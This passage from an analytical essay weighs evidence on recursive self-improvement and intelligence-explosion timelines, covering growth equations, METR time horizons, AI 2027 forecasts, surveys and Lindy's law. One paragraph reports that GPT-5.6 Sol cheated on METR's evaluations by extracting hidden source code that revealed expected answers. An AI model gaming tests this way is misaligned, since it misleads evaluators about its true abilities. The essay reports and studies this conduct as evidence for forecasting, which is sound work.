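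Thorstad is probably right about that, but the growth equation already includes it as β. Ideas can get harder to find while progress accelerates, as long as the research workforce grows fast enough, and his example of computer chips illustrates this. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, so the industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold, or about four doublings, to maintain that pace. This implies an r of about 5, far above the threshold. Faster chips did not cause an explosion, because people were still doing the research and each generation of chips needed expensive new factories.

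Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. Even if coding were instantaneous, for example, researchers would still have to wait for their experiments. This objection is serious, and the conflicting estimates of σ do not resolve it. His argument from physical limits, such as transistors being only about ten atoms wide, applies less to an intelligence explosion driven by software, which could begin on existing chips.

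Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. For example, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. Ord answers this kind of argument by noting that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially when measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither description is more correct, so "linear" progress may only reflect the choice of units. Ord's point does not cover all of Thorstad's examples, which include weather forecasting and the prediction of oil reserves.

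Chalmers supported his version of the argument by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their difference in ability was modest, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He is right that it shows nothing about returns many generations later. By the same reasoning, a slowdown measured in today's LLMs would not show what future returns will be.

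Thorstad makes a strong case against confidence that growth will continue over many orders of magnitude. His case is weaker against the loop claim, which could be true even if progress accelerated for only a few years and then hit one of the limits he describes.

### What would carry over to a successor

The growth equation has no term for the paradigm, so LLMs falling short cannot refute it. But the values of λ, β, σ and the generation time depend on how research is done, and a change of paradigm would change some of them more than others.

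| Quantity | What would happen to it under a successor |
|---|---|
| Computing power, C | Carries over if the successor runs well on the same chips |
| Duplicated effort, λ | Mostly carries over, since it depends on how researchers divide their work |
| Ideas getting harder to find, β | The tendency carries over, but the measured value may not |
| Ability of labour to replace computing, σ | Starts largely afresh, since it depends on how large experiments have to be |
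| Generation time | Starts afresh, since it depends on how long training takes |
| Highest efficiency or intelligence reachable | May be much higher or lower |

β is the part of the equation that comes closest to being evidence about AI in general. Thorstad is right that some discoveries are easier than others in any field, so ideas should eventually get harder to find in every paradigm. But a measured value of β describes how quickly researchers use up the improvements to a particular kind of system. A new kind of system may have easy improvements that nobody has looked for yet, and Thorstad accepts that returns early in research are often constant or even increasing.

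The last row concerns how far self-improvement can go within one paradigm. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best intelligence achievable with the same computing power. If LLMs could improve only LLMs, progress might accelerate for a while and then stop at such a limit.

A forecaster can express this as a correlation. Suppose they expect r to be 1.2 both for LLMs and for whatever comes next, are equally uncertain about each, with roughly bell-shaped uncertainty, and think the two values have a correlation of 0.5. If an exact measurement puts r for LLMs at 0.8, they should lower their estimate for the successor by half the difference, to 1.0. If the measurement is 1.6, they should raise it to 1.4. A noisy measurement should change their estimate less. Present estimates range from about 0.3 to 2 under reasonable assumptions, so they justify only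 a small change.

There is little evidence about the correlation. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were above 1 in all three fields they studied, but those fields all use deep learning, and a successor paradigm might not. The r of about 5 for computer chips suggests that r can differ greatly between technologies, which is a reason to assume a low correlation.

The measurements for language models may already combine two paradigms. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from the change from LSTMs to transformers, and refinements within each design contributed much less. AI systems doing research that could only refine transformers would then get lower returns than the historical average. To match that average, they would have to find changes as large as the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that such changes can look unimpressive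 in small experiments. The loop claim would then depend partly on whether LLMs can invent their own successor, which Byrnes doubts they will ever be able to do.

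## The record of large language models since 2024 and how forecasters responded

Between late 2024 and August 2025, many people thought LLMs had begun to fall short, and forecasters pushed their predicted dates back. By November 2026, LLMs were completing programming tasks that take an expert about a week, one had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and forecasters had brought their dates forward. Their records let us check whether they changed their minds by the right amount and about the right claim.

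### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

For years, developers improved LLMs mainly by spending more on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic, wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that it was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every test, and that even OpenAI said in its technical report that it was not a frontier model.

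People expected much more of GPT-5. In February 2025 Sam Altman said, "I don't think I'm going to be smarter than GPT-5." After its release in August, he said that models had "already saturated the chat use case". EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025) contrasted the two remarks and suggested that LLMs might be nearing their limits. But Altman's second remark was only about chat, and a model can answer everyday questions about as well as anyone needs and still have a lot of room to improve at programming.

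METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were fairly good arguments for expecting about 8 hours by then. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than in the past. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run.

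GPT-5 therefore fell short of the boldest forecasts but was slightly ahead of the historical trend. Forecasters who had expected 8 hours had reason to lower their probability of an early intelligence explosion, while those who had expected the old trend to continue had a small reason to raise theirs.

### How little one release can show

Some people drew much stronger conclusions. One reader of tdo's post thought GPT-5 was strong evidence against the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The reader used a stricter time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, while a graph of the forecast showed 4 hours by the end of the year.

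The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, later acknowledged an error in a graph it had shared. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario's dates. Compared with that run, LLMs were improving on this measure about as fast as the scenario required.

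One release would have shown little even with a correct graph, because the measurements are uncertain. In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and often guessed how long people would take to do them.

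A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether time horizons double every 4 months or every 7, and knows the starting point exactly. Treat the measurement error as bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and as wide as the interval for Opus 4.6. A new model comes out, and its score is exactly what the 4-month theory predicts. The Bayes factor in favour of that theory depends on how much time has passed:

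| Time since the starting point | Gap between the two predictions | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.2-fold | 1.04 |
| 12 months | 2.4-fold | 2.6 |
| 24 months | 5.9-fold | 46 |

A release after 2.5 months, the interval between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, barely distinguishes the theories, even though they imply very different futures. Two years of data would nearly settle which theory is right. This calculation leaves out differences between companies and the chance that a particular model is a dud.

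Cheating adds further uncertainty to time-horizon estimates. METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how evaluators treated its attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same software.

A release that is weak evidence about LLMs is even weaker evidence about intelligence explosions. A Bayes factor of 1.04 for the speed of LLM progress can shift the timing claim only by changing the route claim, and it has almost no effect on the loop claim.

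### Longer tasks and mathematical proofs

Developers responded to disappointing gains from pretraining by relying more on reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model. Carlini pointed out in March 2025 that people had been talking about a plateau only six months earlier, before models trained in this way appeared. He advised anyone who believed in a fundamental limit to name it in advance and admit they were wrong if an LLM passed it.

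The slowdown in pretraining was real, or at least developers acted as if it was. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was still that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. But larger pretraining runs were only one way to improve LLMs. When they became less rewarding, developers changed what Lakatos would call the protective belt of the LLM research programme and kept its core. The revised programme then produced results its critics had not expected, which makes it progressive in Lakatos's sense.

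By January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November it was about a work week and was doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, this is about 17 times GPT-5's time horizon, although METR has added longer tasks since it measured GPT-5. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR had forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40.

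LLMs improved even more strikingly at mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's LLM. The communities behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

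Mathematics has unusually reliable feedback, however, and progress elsewhere has been less even. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal reports that the models in METR's November update still fell short of people on work that requires judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own office to six models, including the two that lead its general index of ability, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The gap matters for recursive self-improvement because choosing research questions also requires judgement, and LLMs have done badly at choosing them in trials.

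### The predictions in *A Bear Case*

In March 2025, soon after GPT-4.5 came out, Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case*, a set of predictions about where LLMs would fail. Ruthenis called it a baseline view rather than a firm commitment. The essay is more useful than most sceptical essays because many of its predictions are specific enough to check.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
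| Ever larger models, up to GPT-6, will bring only subtle improvements | Wrong about GPT-6; mostly untested for larger pretraining runs |
| Reinforcement learning will not generalise far beyond tasks with easy checks | Partly right: progress is fastest on such tasks, and judgement lags behind |
| LLM agents will keep breaking down on complex projects | Wrong for software tasks of up to about a week |
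| Longer reasoning probably will not solve mathematics | Looks wrong, though "solved" has no definition |
| Reports of AI making discoveries on its own will prove misleading or selective | Wrong for mathematics, where computers have checked the proofs |
| Other views of LLMs will have lost their credibility by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| LLMs will still be only tools in the 2030s | Open |

The first prediction is the hardest to score. Ruthenis meant models trained with about 1,000 and 10,000 times as much computing, and foresaw that OpenAI might call something else GPT-5. If developers never train such models, the prediction may never be tested. But Ruthenis also wrote that no known way of improving LLMs would be enough to reach AGI. Readers who took this to mean that GPT-6 would be unimpressive would have been badly misled.

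Ruthenis deserves credit for distinguishing checkable from uncheckable work in the second prediction, but overestimated how much this difference would hold LLMs back. Ruthenis also wrote that solving mathematics might invalidate the other predictions. This exception was published before the successes, so it is not an after-the-fact excuse. AI has not solved mathematics, but it has come much closer than Ruthenis expected, and the exception therefore now requires a substantial change of mind.

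The essay had a low opinion of LLMs, but Ruthenis thought another approach would probably appear within 5 to 15 years and that, by default, everyone would die within a year of its discovery. The sceptical predictions were about the route claim, so their failure makes both the LLM route and early dates more likely. It does not show that progress would be less explosive if another approach came first.

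One commenter complained that the observations Ruthenis said would prompt a change of mind amounted to LLMs already being AGI. Another replied that easier tests can mislead, since people once thought that playing chess required general intelligence. Both had a point, because a sceptic who waits for the final achievement will change their mind too late to be useful, but an LLM may reach an easier milestone by a narrow method and force a sceptic who named it to concede too much.

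### Two more cautious forecasts

Some forecasters expected substantial progress but thought the leading companies were too optimistic. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that Anthropic's forecast would be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027. It predicted that AI in early 2027 would perhaps double the speed of research engineering and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day.

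The second part of Redwood's forecast was too low. LLMs could do about half of METR's week-long tasks before 2027 began, though Redwood had in mind engineering work inside an AI company, which may be harder. The doubt about Anthropic's date is still reasonable, since LLMs do not yet match people at judgement.

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, an essay responding to the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. The prediction is already doubtful under the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, because LLMs write much of the code that companies use to build their successors. It could still come true if "meaningfully" requires AI to run the research by itself. The prediction will have little value as a test unless its author chooses between these readings before the deadline.

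### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* tells a detailed story, with dates and figures, about a fictional leading company. Its main authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. When they published it, the scenario's 2027 date for AGI was earlier than either author's median, which was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Lifland later explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that rewriting a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work.

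| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
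| China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |

The AI Futures Project estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A simple average over all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%.

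The authors scored their own work, and they admitted that some of its correct statements were easy because they were already true in April 2025. Still, the scenario was right about revenue and predicted abilities only somewhat too early, so it has done much better than the forecasts of the 1960s. Its most important claim, that AI will become superintelligent within about a year of automating programming, has not yet been tested, and the table contains no evidence about it.

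### How far the forecasters moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland kept unusually full records of their forecasts. The dates below are their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasts made up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
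|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The range in the last row covers all the authors of the November forecast, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

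The shift to later forecasts in 2025 was only partly a response to LLMs. Kokotajlo said the slowdown in pretraining had shaped his intuitions when he moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, but his main reason was an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland moved his to 2033 partly because his group corrected its forecasting model after a critic called titotal found mistakes in it, and partly because of METR's trial in which AI made programmers slower. Newspapers then reported the later dates as a retreat from the scenario, and some exaggerated the change by comparing the earlier most likely year with a new median.

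The reasons AI Futures Project gave in April 2026 were mostly about LLMs. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster growth in time horizons, the quality of Opus 4.6 and the rapid spread of coding agents. These are good reasons to give the route claim a higher probability and to forecast earlier dates.

Almost all these revisions changed the timing claim but not the loop claim. The main exception came in August 2026, when the group changed its model to account for the time needed to retrain an AI system before it can use a new discovery. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, although the same update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. The group made the change to correct an omission in the model, not in response to anything LLMs had done.

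A change in a forecaster's median date can make a change of mind look much larger than it is. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised that to 40%. The AI Futures Project estimates that this moved his median from about 2070 to about 2050, but going from 30% to 40% takes a Bayes factor of only about 1.6. When a forecast is spread over many decades, weak evidence can shift the median a long way. Probabilities for a fixed date are easier to compare, and forecasters should publish them more often.

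Larger groups of forecasters also made errors in both directions. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that overestimating benchmark scores should not change the group's views much. It makes an exception for individuals, because those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to make the boldest benchmark forecasts. A forecaster who thinks benchmarks have little to do with human-level AI has less reason to change their predicted date for it.

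Many individual forecasts were also too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini expressed surprise that a few people in an online forecasting exercise were 90% confident that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. People with ranges that narrow will mistake ordinary noise for important new evidence.

### The response to METR's report

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters called the report their biggest single reason for expecting a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without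 AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest AI progress of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. One can reproduce their figure by counting the acceleration in doublings:

2^0.8 = 1.74

They found this astonishing because even their most aggressive model had given it less than a 4% chance. It also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though three months earlier the group had judged that events were running behind that scenario.

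When a result is that improbable, the measurement may be wrong, and this one was very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and took no payment for the assessment. They mainly measured Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its contribution would be 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3.

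METR suggested two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or those models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. The public can't easily judge between these explanations because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, and METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Jeffrey conditionalisation, the rule for uncertain evidence, suggests how far to move. Suppose a forecaster gave a superhuman AI researcher a 20% chance by the end of 2027. They would raise this to 80% if they were sure that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, and leave it at 20% if they were sure that it had not. If they are 60% confident in the estimate, their new probability is

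0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

Even someone with serious doubts about the report could therefore justify a large revision. Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of these extrapolated Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Most of this shift should have been in beliefs about the timing claim. If AI has made research 1.7 times as fast while people still direct it, LLMs are more likely to be able to automate the rest. This gives the loop claim only modest support, because good tools alone could have produced a single gain of this size. Lifland and colleagues considered a scenario in which AI's contribution had risen from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. That would be stronger evidence for the loop claim, but the May figure is even less certain than the November figure.

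### Were the forecasters too easily moved?

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back in less than two years. Such a reversal can be rational, because evidence can favor a later date and then an earlier one, but there is a limit to how much a probability should move on average.

If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, the sum of the squared changes in their probability until the question is settled will average p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. This follows from the expected change always being zero. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 should have an average total of 0.25.

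Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 started at 0.5, fell to 0.15 during 2025 and was back at 0.5 in November 2026. Kokotajlo's medians suggest something like this, though the 0.15 is a guess. Each change was 0.35, so the squares of the two changes add up to 0.245. The squares of the remaining changes will add another 0.25 on average before the question is settled. The expected total is now about 0.5, twice the 0.25 it should have been at the start.

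One forecaster can exceed the average by bad luck, so this is only weak evidence that some of the movement was a reaction to noise. The forecaster could have avoided much of that movement by treating GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as two uncertain points on a long trend. The same caution applies to METR's report, which is one uncertain measurement of one company, although it contains far more information than a single benchmark score.

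The forecasters who changed their estimates at least published their numbers and reasons. Someone who gave no probabilities in 2025 could now claim to have expected everything that happened, and nobody could disprove it.

### What surveys ask researchers

Surveys cover a wider range of opinion than a few public forecasters, but their questions usually cover the three claims separately or combine them. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked the clearest question about the route claim. In its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

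In the survey question, "scaling up current approaches" could mean only larger pretraining runs, or it could include reinforcement learning and agents. Someone who answered "unlikely" with only pretraining in mind could have expected most of what happened in 2026, so the result is weaker evidence against LLMs than people who quote it often suggest. The question also did not mention an intelligence explosion, and it gave no date, so the answers don't show how soon respondents expected AGI from another approach.

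In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and asked some of them about something close to the loop claim. They read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that about half of them gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. The question assumes that AI already does the research, so a respondent who thought LLMs were a dead end could still agree. However, it concerns technology in general, and someone could accept the loop claim for AI software while doubting that factories and laboratories would speed up so much.

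Field and colleagues could ask follow-up questions in their 25 interviews. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process no longer needs people. They asked whether participants expected this and which parts they doubted. This definition is stricter than the loop claim, because progress could accelerate greatly while people still made some of the decisions.

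The interviewers also asked what would change participants' minds, and some of the answers can now be checked. One researcher at a leading company was watching for a time horizon of 40 hours. The researcher thought this might take another five doublings at about four months each, or until roughly spring 2027, but LLMs reached it by November 2026. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models improve at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. The TASTE results suggest that this has not happened, since newer models did no better than chance at choosing between research proposals. The two researchers might therefore reasonably have changed their views in opposite directions during the same year.

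None of these surveys asked how likely recursive self-improvement would be if LLMs failed. Field and colleagues came closest, with an optional follow-up question about whether AI research would rely on LLMs, combinations of systems or new paradigms. Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question is about the route to AGI, but it covers deep learning as a whole rather than LLMs alone.

A survey could fill this gap by asking for the probability of an intelligence explosion by 2040, and then for the same probability assuming that LLMs never automate AI research and no LLM invents the method that does. By Strevens's formula, someone who answered 50% and 29% would imply that, if an explosion happens by 2040, LLMs are 60% likely to be the route.

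## If a different kind of AI comes next: how soon and how sudden

A forecaster who gives LLMs a 60% chance of being the route to an intelligence explosion by 2040 leaves 40% for every other route, and the rest of the forecast depends on that 40% if LLMs fall short. In the earlier example, P(H) fell from 0.5 to 0.29. Even 0.29 depends on somebody finding a successor in time, the successor being able to automate AI research, and progress then accelerating. Probabilities of 57%, 85% and 60% for these three steps would be enough, since they multiply to 0.29.

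A shortfall hardly changes the last of these, the loop claim. The other two depend on what might replace LLMs, as does the speed of any intelligence explosion that follows. A successor could take a long time to arrive and still produce a very fast takeoff.

### Lindy's law and the next paradigm

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed a way to estimate how long the wait for a new paradigm might be. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Researchers invented transformers nine years ago, so his middle estimate for an equally important advance is nine years from now. If T years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the probability of the next one within t years is

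t / (T + t)

With T = 9, this gives a 25% chance within three years and 53% within ten. The 57% above is the chance within twelve years, which leaves two years to develop the new method before 2040. Alexander concludes that someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end should still give a 25% chance to an equally important advance within three years, which is about when LLM enthusiasts expect human-level AI.

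The formula comes from the astrophysicist Richard Gott. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, it is equally likely to be any fraction of the way through. If it is T years old, it will end within the next t years when that fraction is greater than T/(T + t), which has probability t/(T + t). Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it lasted 20.

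Caves (2000) showed in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that this reasoning fails in general. Once you know how old something is, you are no longer seeing it at a random moment of its life. A sound estimate starts from what you already believed about how long such things last, and uses the present age only to rule out shorter lifespans. Gott's formula gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. Caves found that the formula suits only someone who cannot identify any natural timescale for the thing.

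Alexander accepts a similar limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance" and says it is better to understand the process when possible. Unlike the time needed to build a data centre, the time needed to come up with a new idea is unknown, so people forecasting new paradigms are fairly close to true ignorance.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) gives the law a better foundation. The effect also arises when something happens at a constant but unknown rate, because a long wait is evidence that the rate is low. This argument doesn't assume that we are observing at a random moment.

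### One interval and the choice of starting date

Alexander's nine years are a single observation, and the result depends heavily on which earlier advance he measures from. His essay lists several, and the formula gives very different answers for them:

| Last advance as large as the one needed | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length (2024) | 60% | 83% |
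| Transformers (2017) | 25% | 53% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptrons (1967) | 5% | 14% |

Lindy's law cannot determine which row is right. Someone who thinks LLMs need one more improvement like long reasoning should expect it very soon, while someone who thinks AI took a wrong turn in the 1960s should expect a long wait. Alexander's choice to calculate the two middle rows is reasonable because most critics of LLMs want a change of about that size.

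Ord's version makes it possible to use more of the record. Suppose that advances at least as large as the transformer arrive at a constant rate, and that every rate seemed equally likely beforehand. If n of them arrived in the last S years, the chance of another within t years is

1 − (S / (S + t))^(n + 1)

A record of nine years with no new paradigm gives exactly Alexander's formula. The 59 years since 1967 contain two new paradigms, deep learning and transformers, and using the whole period gives a 14% chance of another within three years and a 37% chance within ten. The longer record lowers the three-year figure by nearly half. That is probably too much, because far more people work on AI now than in the 1970s, so recent years should count for more.

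Another problem is that people often recognise a paradigm only years after its invention. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012, two years after Alexander's date for its invention. A successor to LLMs may already exist in an obscure paper, in which case the remaining wait is only for someone to notice it and make it work.

### Would the next wait be longer or shorter?

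The next paradigm might be harder to find than the last one, since researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Alexander replies that growing fields attract more researchers, which roughly cancels this effect. AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI systems will increasingly help with it, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on how long the next paradigm will take to arrive.

This reply is weaker if LLMs have already fallen short. Investors might then leave, as they did after earlier paradigms failed, and LLMs would presumably contribute less to the search than Alexander expects. If they had fallen short only in judgement, they could still help considerably by writing code and running experiments.

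Alexander also thinks the leading companies will not risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects "a few months of confusion" in which the companies try out proposals they already have. One reader of Astral Codex Ten found this persuasive, because all the companies could switch to basic research at the same time. But the reader also thought that companies in a race were probably already working hard on every available idea. To the extent that this is true, a stall would add less new effort, and the search for new paradigms so far would count as a modest failure.

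History suggests that the gap would be longer than a few months. Neural networks had already been proposed when confidence in symbolic AI collapsed in the 1970s, but they took decades to replace it. Much of that delay came from slow computers, however, and computing power is no longer so scarce. Alexander uses the same point to argue that a new paradigm would develop quickly. He attributes most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat.

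A new paradigm might not lead to AI that can do research right away, or at all. If developing the new method takes two years, it has to appear within eight years to matter within ten, which lowers Alexander's estimate from 53% to 47%. If the first new paradigm has an even chance of being good enough, the estimate falls to about 24%, plus a little for the possibility that a second one arrives in time.

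A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* made a similar guess by a different method, giving AGI about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade if the present wave of progress fizzled. The main reason was the falling price of computing. By the commenter's rough estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. Buying that much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030, so many more people will be able to experiment at that scale.

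Another commenter was not convinced, and argued that neuroscientists have looked for the brain's learning method for a long time and that some intelligent behaviour from LLMs does not show that only one insight is missing. The comparison with a single lifetime also leaves out evolution, which took vastly more trial and error to produce the brain. The first commenter gave this some weight, which is one reason the estimate was only 20%.

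In the same discussion, Greenblatt gave the kind of estimate that is missing from surveys. He thought that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that LLMs, including those trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, will be the main route to full automation of AI research. He had not thought about this figure very carefully, but could not imagine going below 30% or above 90%. By Strevens's formula, an estimate of 65% means that ruling out the LLM route would multiply the odds of AGI before 2035 by 0.35. The factor would be 0.7 for an estimate of 30% and 0.1 for an estimate of 90%.

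### What LLMs may be missing

Which row of the Lindy table a forecaster should choose depends on what LLMs lack, and critics of LLMs disagree about this. Yann LeCun thinks AI should learn how the physical world works, largely from video, and use that knowledge to plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that would build such systems. A successor to LLMs of this type would be another kind of deep learning, so the 2017 row suits it.

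Gary Marcus wants a larger change. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he answered "Probably so", and he has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Combining them might need an advance as big as deep learning itself, though researchers would not have to start from scratch.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use ever more computing, namely learning and search, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. According to the blog youngju.dev (2026), Sutton's view is that LLMs have scaled up learning but are still weak at search, meaning interaction with the world that creates new data. They learn from human text, which is finite and second-hand, so they might be the largest attempt so far to build in human knowledge rather than a success for Sutton's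 principle.

This criticism applies less now that LLMs also learn from their own attempts at problems, through reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks the change is smaller than it looks. His 2026 essay *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* replies to people who think reinforcement learning has made LLMs a different kind of system.

Byrnes's candidate for the missing ability is continual learning, acquiring new knowledge and skills indefinitely, as people do. Developers normally freeze an LLM's connection strengths before releasing it, so it learns nothing permanent from its work. Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that copying human text cannot teach a system to learn continually. A commenter objected that a system that stores what it learns in a database is also learning. The same discussion cites a February 2026 method from the company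 Sakana AI for quickly updating an LLM with the contents of a document.

If developers can add continual learning to LLMs, the gap might close without any new paradigm, and the first row of the table would apply. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes how powerful the result could be, predicting that within a decade or two there will be billions of humanlike intelligences that can copy and merge everything they learn. One of these systems could pass what it learns directly to all the others, whereas a human expert has to teach each colleague.

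### Byrnes's case for a sudden successor

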